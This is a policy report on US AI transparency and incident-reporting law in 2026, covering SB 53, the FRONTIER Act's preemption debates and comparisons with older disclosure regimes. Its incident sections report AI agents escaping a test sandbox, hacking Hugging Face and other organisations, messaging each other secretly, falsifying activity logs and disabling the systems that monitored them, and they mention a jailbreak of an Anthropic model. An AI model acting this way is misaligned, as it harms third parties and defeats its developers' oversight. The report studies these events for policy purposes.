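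In exchange, the draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but states could still have regulated how people use them. An explanatory document from Trahan's office said the draft would preempt California's AB 2013 and part of its SB 942, a law on marking AI-generated content, and that the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the draft did not distinguish this from preemption. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override the frontier laws, but the account from Trahan's own office is more reliable.

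Opposition came quickly. Carson called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, objected to restricting what states could do, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, warned that technology companies would use the clause in court to get state measures struck down.

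Their fear was reasonable because the line between developing a model and using it is unclear. If a state bans chatbots that encourage children to harm themselves, a company may have to retrain its model to comply, and could then argue that the state is regulating development.

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought the preemption clause made it harmful overall.

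### The FRONTIER Act

The draft was then split into separate bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven of them, mostly on research and education, cleared the House Science Committee in July. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July with two other Republicans and two other Democrats.

The bill has three tiers of duties. A company in a higher tier must also meet the duties of the lower tiers. The table follows the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

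| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a framework; have an independent audit every year; register with Commerce; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
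| Very large | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed verification organisation to assess continuously whether its precautions are adequate |

The FRONTIER Act's tests for a large developer would cover different companies from those in California's SB 53. A laboratory that has spent $1.2 billion on development but earned only $60 million would be a large developer under the federal bill but exempt from SB 53's main duties. A company that earned $600 million last year but has spent only $800 million on AI development in three years would be a large developer under SB 53 but not under the federal bill.

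The bill is stricter than any of the three state laws in several respects. Any unauthorised access to model weights would count as a reportable incident, even if nobody had been hurt, which would close the largest gap in SB 53. Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company could not comply by publishing weak promises and keeping them. Violations could bring penalties of up to $1 million a day, so a company that published its framework 30 days late could owe up to $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a single violation in California.

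The bill also revives the idea of stopping a dangerous model, which Newsom rejected when he vetoed SB 1047. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, for a maximum of 135 days without a renewal. The developer could seek a hearing and then go to court.

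Some provisions would make the reporting duties less durable. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let officials raise the compute and spending thresholds but not lower them, even if smaller models become dangerous. The top tier's assessments depend on the Commerce Department writing rules within 180 days and licensing organisations to do the assessments. If it licensed none, very large developers could not hire anyone to assess them. The department's unfinished AI rules show that this could happen, although a statutory deadline would at least let opponents sue if the department missed it.

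State attorneys general could choose to receive reports and sue companies themselves. But if the federal Attorney General sued a company for violating the assessment duties, a state could not sue that company over the same violation until the federal case ended. An administration friendly to a developer could therefore delay a stronger state case by bringing a weak one.

### Section 9(b) and the proposal for a floor

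The bill's preemption clause, section 9(b), would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning third-party audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. It would not affect laws that protect minors, laws that apply to businesses generally, rules for companies and people who use AI, or states' own purchasing rules.

This is much narrower than the June draft, and the change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had worried about child safety and privacy laws. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted in support of the bill. Although narrower, section 9(b) still stops states from going beyond the federal requirements in those three areas. Trahan's summary says the clause is aimed at statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The word "new" might let a state argue that its existing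 law survives, but the sponsors plainly did not intend that.

Under a federal ceiling, the reporting duties would depend on federal officials. If a future Commerce Department neglected the reports it received, California could not require its own. The stricter the federal law, the more states would gain from accepting a ceiling, but they would bear the risk that officials stopped enforcing the law.

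On 19 November, after the election, Trahan's office released a new summary that replaces the clause's ceiling with "floor preemption", which would let more protective state laws stand. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting. It would add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors.

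| Proposal | State laws displaced | SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Those specifically regulating model development, for three years | "Federalized" | Displaced |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incidents | Displaced | Probably kept |
| Trahan's proposal, November 2026 | Those less protective than the federal act | Kept where more protective | Probably kept |

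If the final act gave companies seven days to report an incident, New York's 72-hour deadline would stand, and the federal rule would replace California's 15-day deadline. Other comparisons would be harder. If a state required audits twice as often as the federal act but let companies choose unlicensed auditors, lawyers could argue about whether its law was more protective and whether to compare whole laws or single provisions. Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November, so it was unclear who would decide these questions.

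A federal floor would also give the industry less of what it wants, because companies would still have to follow every stricter state law. They would gain only a guarantee that no state's rules were weaker than the federal ones. This may explain why Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. Politico reported that Trahan might go ahead without him.

He had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote in December. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, but their 56 senators are four short of the 60 usually needed to end debate. Trump could also veto a bill that left strict state laws in place. To override him, Democrats would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate.

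## What developers disclosed in 2026, under law and under pressure

The duties in California's SB 53 began on 1 January 2026, making it the first of the surviving state reporting mandates to apply. Those in New York and Illinois were due to follow a year later. Developers published safety documents, as most of the largest had done before the law. But the most important disclosures of the year concerned AI agents that broke out of company tests and attacked other organisations' computers. Those disclosures came from a victim, journalists and the companies' own announcements. California's emergency office concluded that SB 53 did not require a report of the best-known attack.

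Federal officials had no reporting statute to use. They relied on invitations, private requests and, in one case, export controls.

### Frameworks and release reports

At least two leading developers published the kind of document that SB 53 requires when a company releases a model. OpenAI issued a system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February, and Anthropic issued one for its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June. California does not appear to have published a list of the developers the law covers, so outsiders have to work out which companies must publish a framework and look for it on each company's website.

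Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing on 10 August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Her remark is too pessimistic about the published documents, which anyone can check, but it is fair about the reports that companies send to the state in confidence.

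There is little independent evidence about the frameworks' quality. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute's index of nine AI companies found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines. For example, Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

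The index assessed the companies' promises, not their legal compliance, so it does not show that any of the four broke SB 53. The law lets developers weaken their frameworks if they do so openly. But the findings suggest that requiring companies to publish safety policies did not stop them from promising less.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated it. OpenAI had classified GPT-5.3-Codex as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group said the company had released the model without the safeguards required at that level. OpenAI replied that the model did not need them, according to AllMind's *OpenAI appears to have violated California’s AI safety law*.

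According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that if OpenAI's rules were unclear, the company should have clarified them before the release. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". He had a point, but a company that writes itself an ambiguous rule can defend its conduct by choosing the more convenient reading.

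The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state". As far as the public record shows, Attorney General Rob Bonta had not announced a finding on the complaint, or a penalty against any developer under SB 53, by early December 2026.

The complaint still showed how published documents can help, because the Midas Project could compare OpenAI's conduct with the company's stated rules without relying on a regulator or a leak.

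### What the state received in confidence

California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) has not said how many incident reports it has received, and its first anonymised summary of them is not due until 2027. A large developer that assessed the risks of its internal models and followed the standard three-month schedule would have had to send the office about three confidential summaries of those assessments by the end of September 2026.

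OES and the Attorney General may share incident reports with the legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Bauer-Kahan's remark suggests that her committee had learned little this way by August.

Even a count published by OES would be hard to interpret. Zero reports could mean that no incidents had occurred, that companies had failed to notice them, or that companies had decided the incidents did not qualify.

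### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the safety filters that normally block cyberattacks, KQED reported. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, apparently looking for material that would help them pass the test.

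About 1,200 agents found a message board where they could leave each other secret messages, and about 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. The models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July.

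OpenAI therefore disclosed what had happened soon after learning of it. If SB 53 had applied and the company had made the discovery on 20 July, it would have had until 4 August to tell the state. Even under the 72-hour deadline in SB 1047, it would have had until 23 July.

The more serious delay came earlier. Mission Local reported that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. If that activity had been reportable and OpenAI had discovered it as late as 31 May, the 15-day deadline would have fallen on 15 June, 26 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. But a deadline that runs from discovery is of little use when a company does not understand the activity it has detected.

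Most of what the public knows about the attack comes from OpenAI and from outside investigators it chose to admit. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published a report in late August, but OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards were or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin, the lawyer who had worked on SB 1047, said the report was good but barely addressed OpenAI's organisational failures.

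### Whether the attack was a critical safety incident

At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He was right about three of the law's four categories of critical safety incident. Two of the three require that someone be hurt, and there is no sign that anyone was. The third requires a catastrophe, and none occurred.

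The fourth category, a model's deception of its developer, is harder to dismiss. KQED's description of the law omits it, but National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) includes it.

The agents probably deceived OpenAI, because METR found that they had faked parts of their activity logs. SB 53 excludes tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. KQED reported that this exclusion covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that is doubtful because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking. The exclusion better fits an earlier Anthropic test, in which a researcher challenged a version of Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message back.

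The case for a report is weakest on the condition that the deception must materially increase catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents that can escape and attack a company without being told to arguably make a catastrophe more likely. OpenAI could reply that this attack caused nothing close to a catastrophe.

It is unclear which condition OES thought was missing. Snow spoke about two weeks before METR and Redwood published their findings, so he may not have known about the falsified logs. In September, an OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but the statement does not answer the question about deception.

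Because of a concession Wiener made in 2025, SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. Without that requirement, the category would have described the attack on Hugging Face almost exactly, which shows the drawback of waiting until someone is hurt. Industry groups had argued that the state should concentrate on real harm. The Chamber of Progress objected that the bill made developers prepare for hypothetical risks instead of "actual, demonstrable harms", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025).

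Wiener said SB 1047 would have covered the attack. This is plausible because the bill's reportable incidents included models acting without a user's request and critical failures of controls. OpenAI would still have had to decide that the attack demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Calvin said the vetoed bill could also have started mandatory audits, but the first annual audits were due in 2026 and might not have been finished by July.

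Two members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they did not regret opposing it. Khanna still thought the federal government should do the regulating.

### Anthropic's disclosure and the incidents that emerged later

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. According to Lau and colleagues, the company blamed a "misunderstanding" with a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anadolu Agency reported that the faulty tests dated back to April.

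Anthropic's case for staying silent under SB 53 was stronger than OpenAI's. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the models seem to have attacked real targets because of a setup mistake, without having to deceive Anthropic. But the victims suffered real intrusions, and the public learned of them up to about three months later.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer discovered it | When it became public | Reportable under SB 53? |
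|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face; 21 July, from OpenAI | OES said no; arguable under the deception category |
| Anthropic models' attacks on three companies | From April | Unclear | 30 July, from Anthropic | Probably not |
| OpenAI agents' hijacking of a German website | May | Unclear | September, from Reuters | No, according to Mission Local |

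The German case took the longest of any single event to become public. SB 53 set no deadline for telling the public or the website's owner, and OpenAI had not announced the incident before Reuters reported it.

By late September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026). It was searching about 50 petabytes of training and test data for more cases. That month it also disclosed that its agents had interacted unexpectedly with websites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. In its later lawsuit, California described intrusions into foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. SB 53 provides for reports to California, so foreign governments could not rely on it to make an American company warn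 them that its agents had accessed their health records.

Another discovery may fit SB 53 better. OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable the systems that monitored them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If agents did this during ordinary work, the exclusion for tests would not apply, and OpenAI would have had to report it to OES if the agents had deceived the company in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The public cannot find out whether OpenAI made such a report.

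### California turned to older laws

California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) also says his department was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them.

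These remedies go much further than SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation. Infobae reported that OpenAI's review of its agents' past behaviour was costing more than $500,000 a day, so that fine would be less than the cost of two days of the review.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. If those policies were part of its published framework, the same conduct might have violated SB 53. He may have preferred the older laws because they offered stronger remedies, but he has not publicly explained the choice.

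The investigation produced information that SB 53 had not made public. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But Bonta accuses the company of obstruction, saying it answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

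OpenAI rejects this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and had cooperated with Bonta's office, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents, which supports this claim but does not show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

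Other officials also demanded information without using an AI reporting law. Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird led a group from 15 states that questioned OpenAI about the attack, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating several AI laboratories, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and asked for answers by 1 October. Such inquiries can go deeper than a standard report, but they usually begin after officials hear that something went wrong.

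### Voluntary review in Washington

On 2 June 2026, before these incidents became public, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Under the order, a developer could volunteer an advanced model for government testing as much as 30 days ahead of its first release to "trusted partners". The National Security Agency, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had to design a classified process for deciding which models the order covered. In *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) judged that the order, although formally voluntary, went further than any earlier federal intervention in the industry.

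Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted more. He proposed compulsory testing by third parties and a government power to block dangerous releases.

The White House shared its draft standards with leading developers in July but did not publish them. In September, more than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked the administration to release information about the framework, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it, according to LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. There is good reason to keep some tests secret, since a developer could train a model to pass a test it had seen, but that does not explain why the public could not know how long a review lasted or who made the decision.

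### The export controls on Anthropic's models

About two weeks after the administration signed the order, senior officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 voluntarily. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, in Fable 5. Amodei refused the request, arguing that a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify removing access for everyone.

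The administration then placed export controls on both models. Anthropic said it could not block foreign users or foreign employees in real time, so it withdrew the models from the public worldwide, including in the United States.

White House officials first said Anthropic could release the models again only if it guaranteed that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of its frontier models. Security experts said such a guarantee might be impossible. On 26 June, the Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 for about 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories. It lifted the controls completely on 30 June, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that the department "reserves the right to reevaluate".

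The controls led Anthropic to add a safeguard that blocked the jailbreak. The company also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. SB 53 gives California no comparable power to stop the use of a model while its developer fixes a flaw.

Critics objected mainly to the way the government had acted. Four House members from both parties asked Lutnick to explain the legal basis for the controls. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation warned against replacing clear standards with "ad hoc executive actions". Dean Ball, the main author of Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan, said the government's requirements changed constantly and were secret "even to the administration itself". Ball had an interest in the matter because he was about to join OpenAI, but the demands on Anthropic did change a lot in two weeks, which lends his criticism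 some weight.

### The GPT-5.6 preview and the September accord

OpenAI was more cooperative. In late June, at the White House's request, it limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of organisations that the government had vetted. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already had a voluntary testing agreement with the company, ran further safety tests. OpenAI released the models to the public after about two weeks.

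A White House official said the administration had given no formal "green light", because companies took part voluntarily and "no such permission is required or granted". This was legally accurate, but OpenAI had just watched the government force a competitor's models off the market, so it had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion.

Even a thorough review of the version that customers would use would also not have shown whether OpenAI's own test environment was secure. The attack on Hugging Face soon exposed this limit, because GPT-5.6 Sol took part in it while OpenAI was testing the model internally with its safety filters off.

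On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord on what he calls "super intelligence". The companies promised "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The accord also covers outside auditors and board committees, according to an Associated Press report that month. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable, and is not known to require the companies to publish the auditors' findings or report incidents.

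### State duties and federal pressure compared

| | SB 53 | Federal measures in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Every developer above the compute threshold, with the main duties on large ones; few kinds of incident | Companies that agree to take part, or whose models officials decide to restrict |
| Predictability | Duties and deadlines set out in a statute | Unpublished standards and requests that can change within days |
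| Public access | Frameworks and release reports published; incident reports confidential | Review standards unpublished; a classified process for choosing models |
| Legal recourse | The Attorney General can sue for a fine, and the developer can defend itself in court | No formal decision to appeal in a voluntary review; export controls are hard to challenge |

Federal testers can find flaws a developer has missed, as they did in 2025, and officials can act quickly. But outsiders get little evidence of how well the federal approach works. Representative Lori Trahan complained that officials were deciding "company by company who gets access to the newest AI model", without a law, a process or oversight.

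Companies and their customers also have weak legal protection against the federal measures. Legion LegalTech sued over the controls on Anthropic's models, saying they caused "existential" harm to its developers in Canada. The export-control statute exempts the government from much of the usual judicial review, and Commerce lifted the controls before the end of the month, which may have left a court little to decide. SB 53 does not let the public sue, but a developer accused of breaking it can read the rule and argue its case before a judge.

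California's approach is more predictable, but it makes officials rely on definitions that legislators wrote before they knew what would go wrong. Bauer-Kahan said none of the leading developers met SB 53's thresholds for an incident report when the legislature passed it. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) had argued that a federal version would need an agency with the power to change which incidents companies must report, because Congress can take years to amend a law. California can amend its laws faster, and Newsom's office says SB 53 "was designed to be updated". OpenAI, whose leaders opposed SB 1047, called for a stronger version of SB 53 after the attack.

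California had not closed the gap in incident reporting by early December. The audit law that Newsom signed in September gives the state until 1 January 2028 to designate organisations to assess new frontier models. On 18 November, two days after Bonta sued OpenAI, the state published recommendations for further legislation, including safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026).

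## How disclosure duties in other fields survived similar pressure

American duties to report on AI date from October 2023 at the earliest. Governments began requiring companies to disclose their pollution, suppliers and owners before then. Industries and new administrations attacked those duties too, with results that ranged from full restoration to the deletion of data that companies had already filed.

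### Toxic chemicals

The Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) is a public database of the toxic chemicals that American factories and other facilities release. Congress created it by statute in 1986, two years after gas from a pesticide plant killed more than 2,000 people in Bhopal, India. Each facility must report every year how many pounds of each listed chemical it released. Manufacturers and the Reagan administration's Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed the duty, and Congress weakened it by letting companies estimate their releases and omit how dangerous the releases were. According to *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2002), the EPA reported that releases nevertheless fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999, a figure that depends on the companies' own estimates.

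The Clinton administration added more chemicals, power plants and mines to the Toxics Release Inventory. The George W. Bush administration then tried to cut the inventory back, partly at the urging of small-business lobbyists, according to SEJ's *EPA Reverses Bush-Era Toxics Release Inventory Blackout* (2009). OMB Watch (2005), an advocacy group, objected that the EPA wanted to let companies produce ten times as much pollution before they had to report the details, and to collect reports only every other year. The Center for Public Integrity's *EPA deprives public of information on toxics* reports that 122,420 people and groups commented and all but 34 disapproved.

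The EPA kept annual reports but adopted a milder version of the other proposed change in December 2006, which freed more than 3,500 facilities from detailed reporting. Congress reversed it in March 2009 through a clause in a spending act. Crowell & Moring's *Congress Tightens Toxics Release Inventory Reporting for 2008 Chemical Data* credits the clause to Senator Frank Lautenberg, who had also supported the original reporting duty in 1986.

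The inventory is still growing under Trump because Congress ordered EPA to add new PFAS, a family of industrial chemicals that persist in the environment and the human body, every year. In February 2026 the agency added another, which brought the number of PFAS covered to 206 (EPA, 2026).

### Conflict minerals and payments to governments

The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, included two disclosure duties that had little to do with banks. The act required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, to write detailed rules for both.

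An SEC rule requires public companies that need tin, tungsten, tantalum or gold for their products to try to find out whether the metals came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbours, where armed groups have profited from mining. Business groups sued, and a federal appeals court struck down part of the rule on First Amendment grounds. In April 2017, SEC staff said they would not recommend action against companies that skipped the rule's most demanding requirement, which was to trace their supply chains and publish a full report. Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026) confirms that this relief still applied nine years later, although companies had to file a basic report.

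On 2 June 2026, the committee's Republican chairman and vice chairman asked Trump to end, waive or revise the duty. Their letter, from the House Financial Services Committee (2026), cited an estimate that companies had spent $709 million and six million staff hours on compliance. It also cited a GAO finding that the rule had not reduced violence in the Congo, and a study that linked the law to more looting of civilians. These criticisms are serious, especially the possible harm to the people the duty was meant to help. But the statute requires the President to certify that armed groups no longer benefit from the trade before the duty can end, and the criticisms do not show that. He could waive the duty more easily, because he would only have to find that a waiver served national security. The committee had already approved a bill to repeal the duty in January, according to Congress Docket's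 *H.R. 7085* (2026).

Dodd-Frank also requires oil, gas and mining companies to publish what they pay governments, so that citizens can check where the money went. The oil industry persuaded a court to strike down the SEC's first rule in 2013. Congress overturned the second under the Congressional Review Act in February 2017, before any company had filed a report under it.

Congress had left the statute in place, so the SEC still had to write a rule, but it could not issue one that was substantially the same as the previous rule. In December 2020 it adopted a lighter version that exempts most smaller companies and lets a company omit payments that it could not disclose without breaking an older contract, according to Troutman Pepper Locke. Companies filed their first reports in 2024, 14 years after Dodd-Frank became law. Tucker and Holmes (2025) describe the reports as annual and broken down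 by project. A draft bill from the House Financial Services Committee (2025) would repeal the statute itself.

### Company ownership

Congress enacted the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021 as part of a defence bill, overriding Trump's veto. The act required most small companies to tell the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, who owned or controlled them. Its supporters said the information would help investigators uncover abuses of shell companies (Leddy, *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule*). The Treasury expected more than 30 million companies to report.

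Beneficial ownership reporting began in January 2024. Small-business groups and others sued, and court orders repeatedly moved the deadlines. In March 2025 the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the duty against American companies. It then exempted them through an interim final rule, which McDermott's *FinCEN narrows beneficial ownership information reporting requirements* (2026) dates to 26 March. A final rule made the exemption permanent on 14 August 2026. Only certain foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026).

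The Treasury exempted almost every company that the act covered. It could do this because the act let the Treasury Secretary exempt further kinds of company if he found that their reports would neither serve the public interest nor be highly useful to the authorities. Congress probably had narrow categories in mind.

Butler Snow's *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* (2026) notes that the act may yet apply to American companies again. A later administration could restore the reporting duty by rule, but it might have to collect all the data again. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for Millions of Small Business* (2026) announced that FinCEN would delete the data Americans had already filed.

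### Climate risks

In March 2024 the SEC adopted a climate rule requiring public companies to disclose climate risks and, in some cases, greenhouse gas emissions. No statute specifically required the rule, so the SEC relied on its general powers over securities. Business groups and Republican state attorneys general challenged the rule in nine lawsuits. The SEC suspended it on 4 April 2024, before any company had to comply, according to Ballotpedia's *SEC formally proposes rescinding Biden-era climate disclosure rule* (2026).

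In March 2025, under Trump, the SEC voted to stop defending its climate disclosure rule in court. In September the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court hearing the case, refused to decide the rule's fate for the agency. It paused the litigation until the SEC either resumed its defence or reconsidered the rule through notice and comment. The court wrote that the decision was "the agency's responsibility", according to Mondaq's *Eighth Circuit Orders SEC to Either Defend Climate Disclosure Regulation or Write*.

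On 29 May 2026, 16 months after Trump took office, the SEC proposed repealing the entire rule, and comments closed on 3 August. Earlier in May, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had asked the court to strike it down. A court ruling could have suited opponents better than a repeal, because a finding that the SEC lacked authority would also have constrained later commissions.

SEC chairman Paul Atkins said that disclosure duties should cover information that matters to investors and should not in practice dictate how companies behave (SEC, 2026). Kathy Fallon of the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, told the Associated Press (2026) that the climate disclosure rule was imperfect but would have given investors consistent information. Companies must still disclose climate risks that are material to their business (Venable, *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*, 2026).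 Each company judges what is material, so investors may struggle to compare disclosures.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. Since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documents for regulators and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the European Commission, test the models and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. A model the size of Meta's largest from 2024, which needs about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, would therefore be covered in Europe but not in California.

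The act's "high-risk" duties cover a much wider range of organisations, including those that use AI to screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were also late. The Commission could not suspend the duties without the approval of the European Parliament and the member states, so it proposed an amendment in November 2025. The National Law Review reported that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk deadline.

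| Duties | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Already in effect |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

### The theory of Fung, Graham and Weil

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied why some disclosure policies improve while others get worse. They call a policy sustainable if, over time, it covers more of the problem, produces more accurate information and attracts more users. *What Makes Transparency Sustainable?*, a chapter of their 2007 book *Full Disclosure*, applies this test to 15 American policies.

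An argument by the political scientist James Q. Wilson can be illustrated with a reporting duty that costs each of 15 companies $1 million a year and is worth $1 a year to each of 100 million people. The duty is worthwhile, since its $100 million benefit far exceeds its $15 million cost. But each company has good reason to hire a lobbyist, while few people would write even one letter to save a dollar. Legislators often pass such duties after a scandal or disaster, when the public is paying attention, but the companies have the advantage once that attention fades.

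Fung and his co-authors find two ways to overcome this problem. Users can organise, or find groups and politicians to act for them. Some of the companies required to report may also come to benefit. For example, food manufacturers supported national nutrition labels partly because they wanted to avoid different rules in each state, and companies that had already cut their pollution pressed for the TRI to cover industries it had exempted. They combine the two factors to predict how well a policy will last.

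| | Strong user groups | Weak user groups |
|---|---|---|
| Many disclosers benefit | High: nutrition labels | Low: proposed reports on hospital errors |
| Few disclosers benefit | Moderate: campaign donations | Lowest: union finances |

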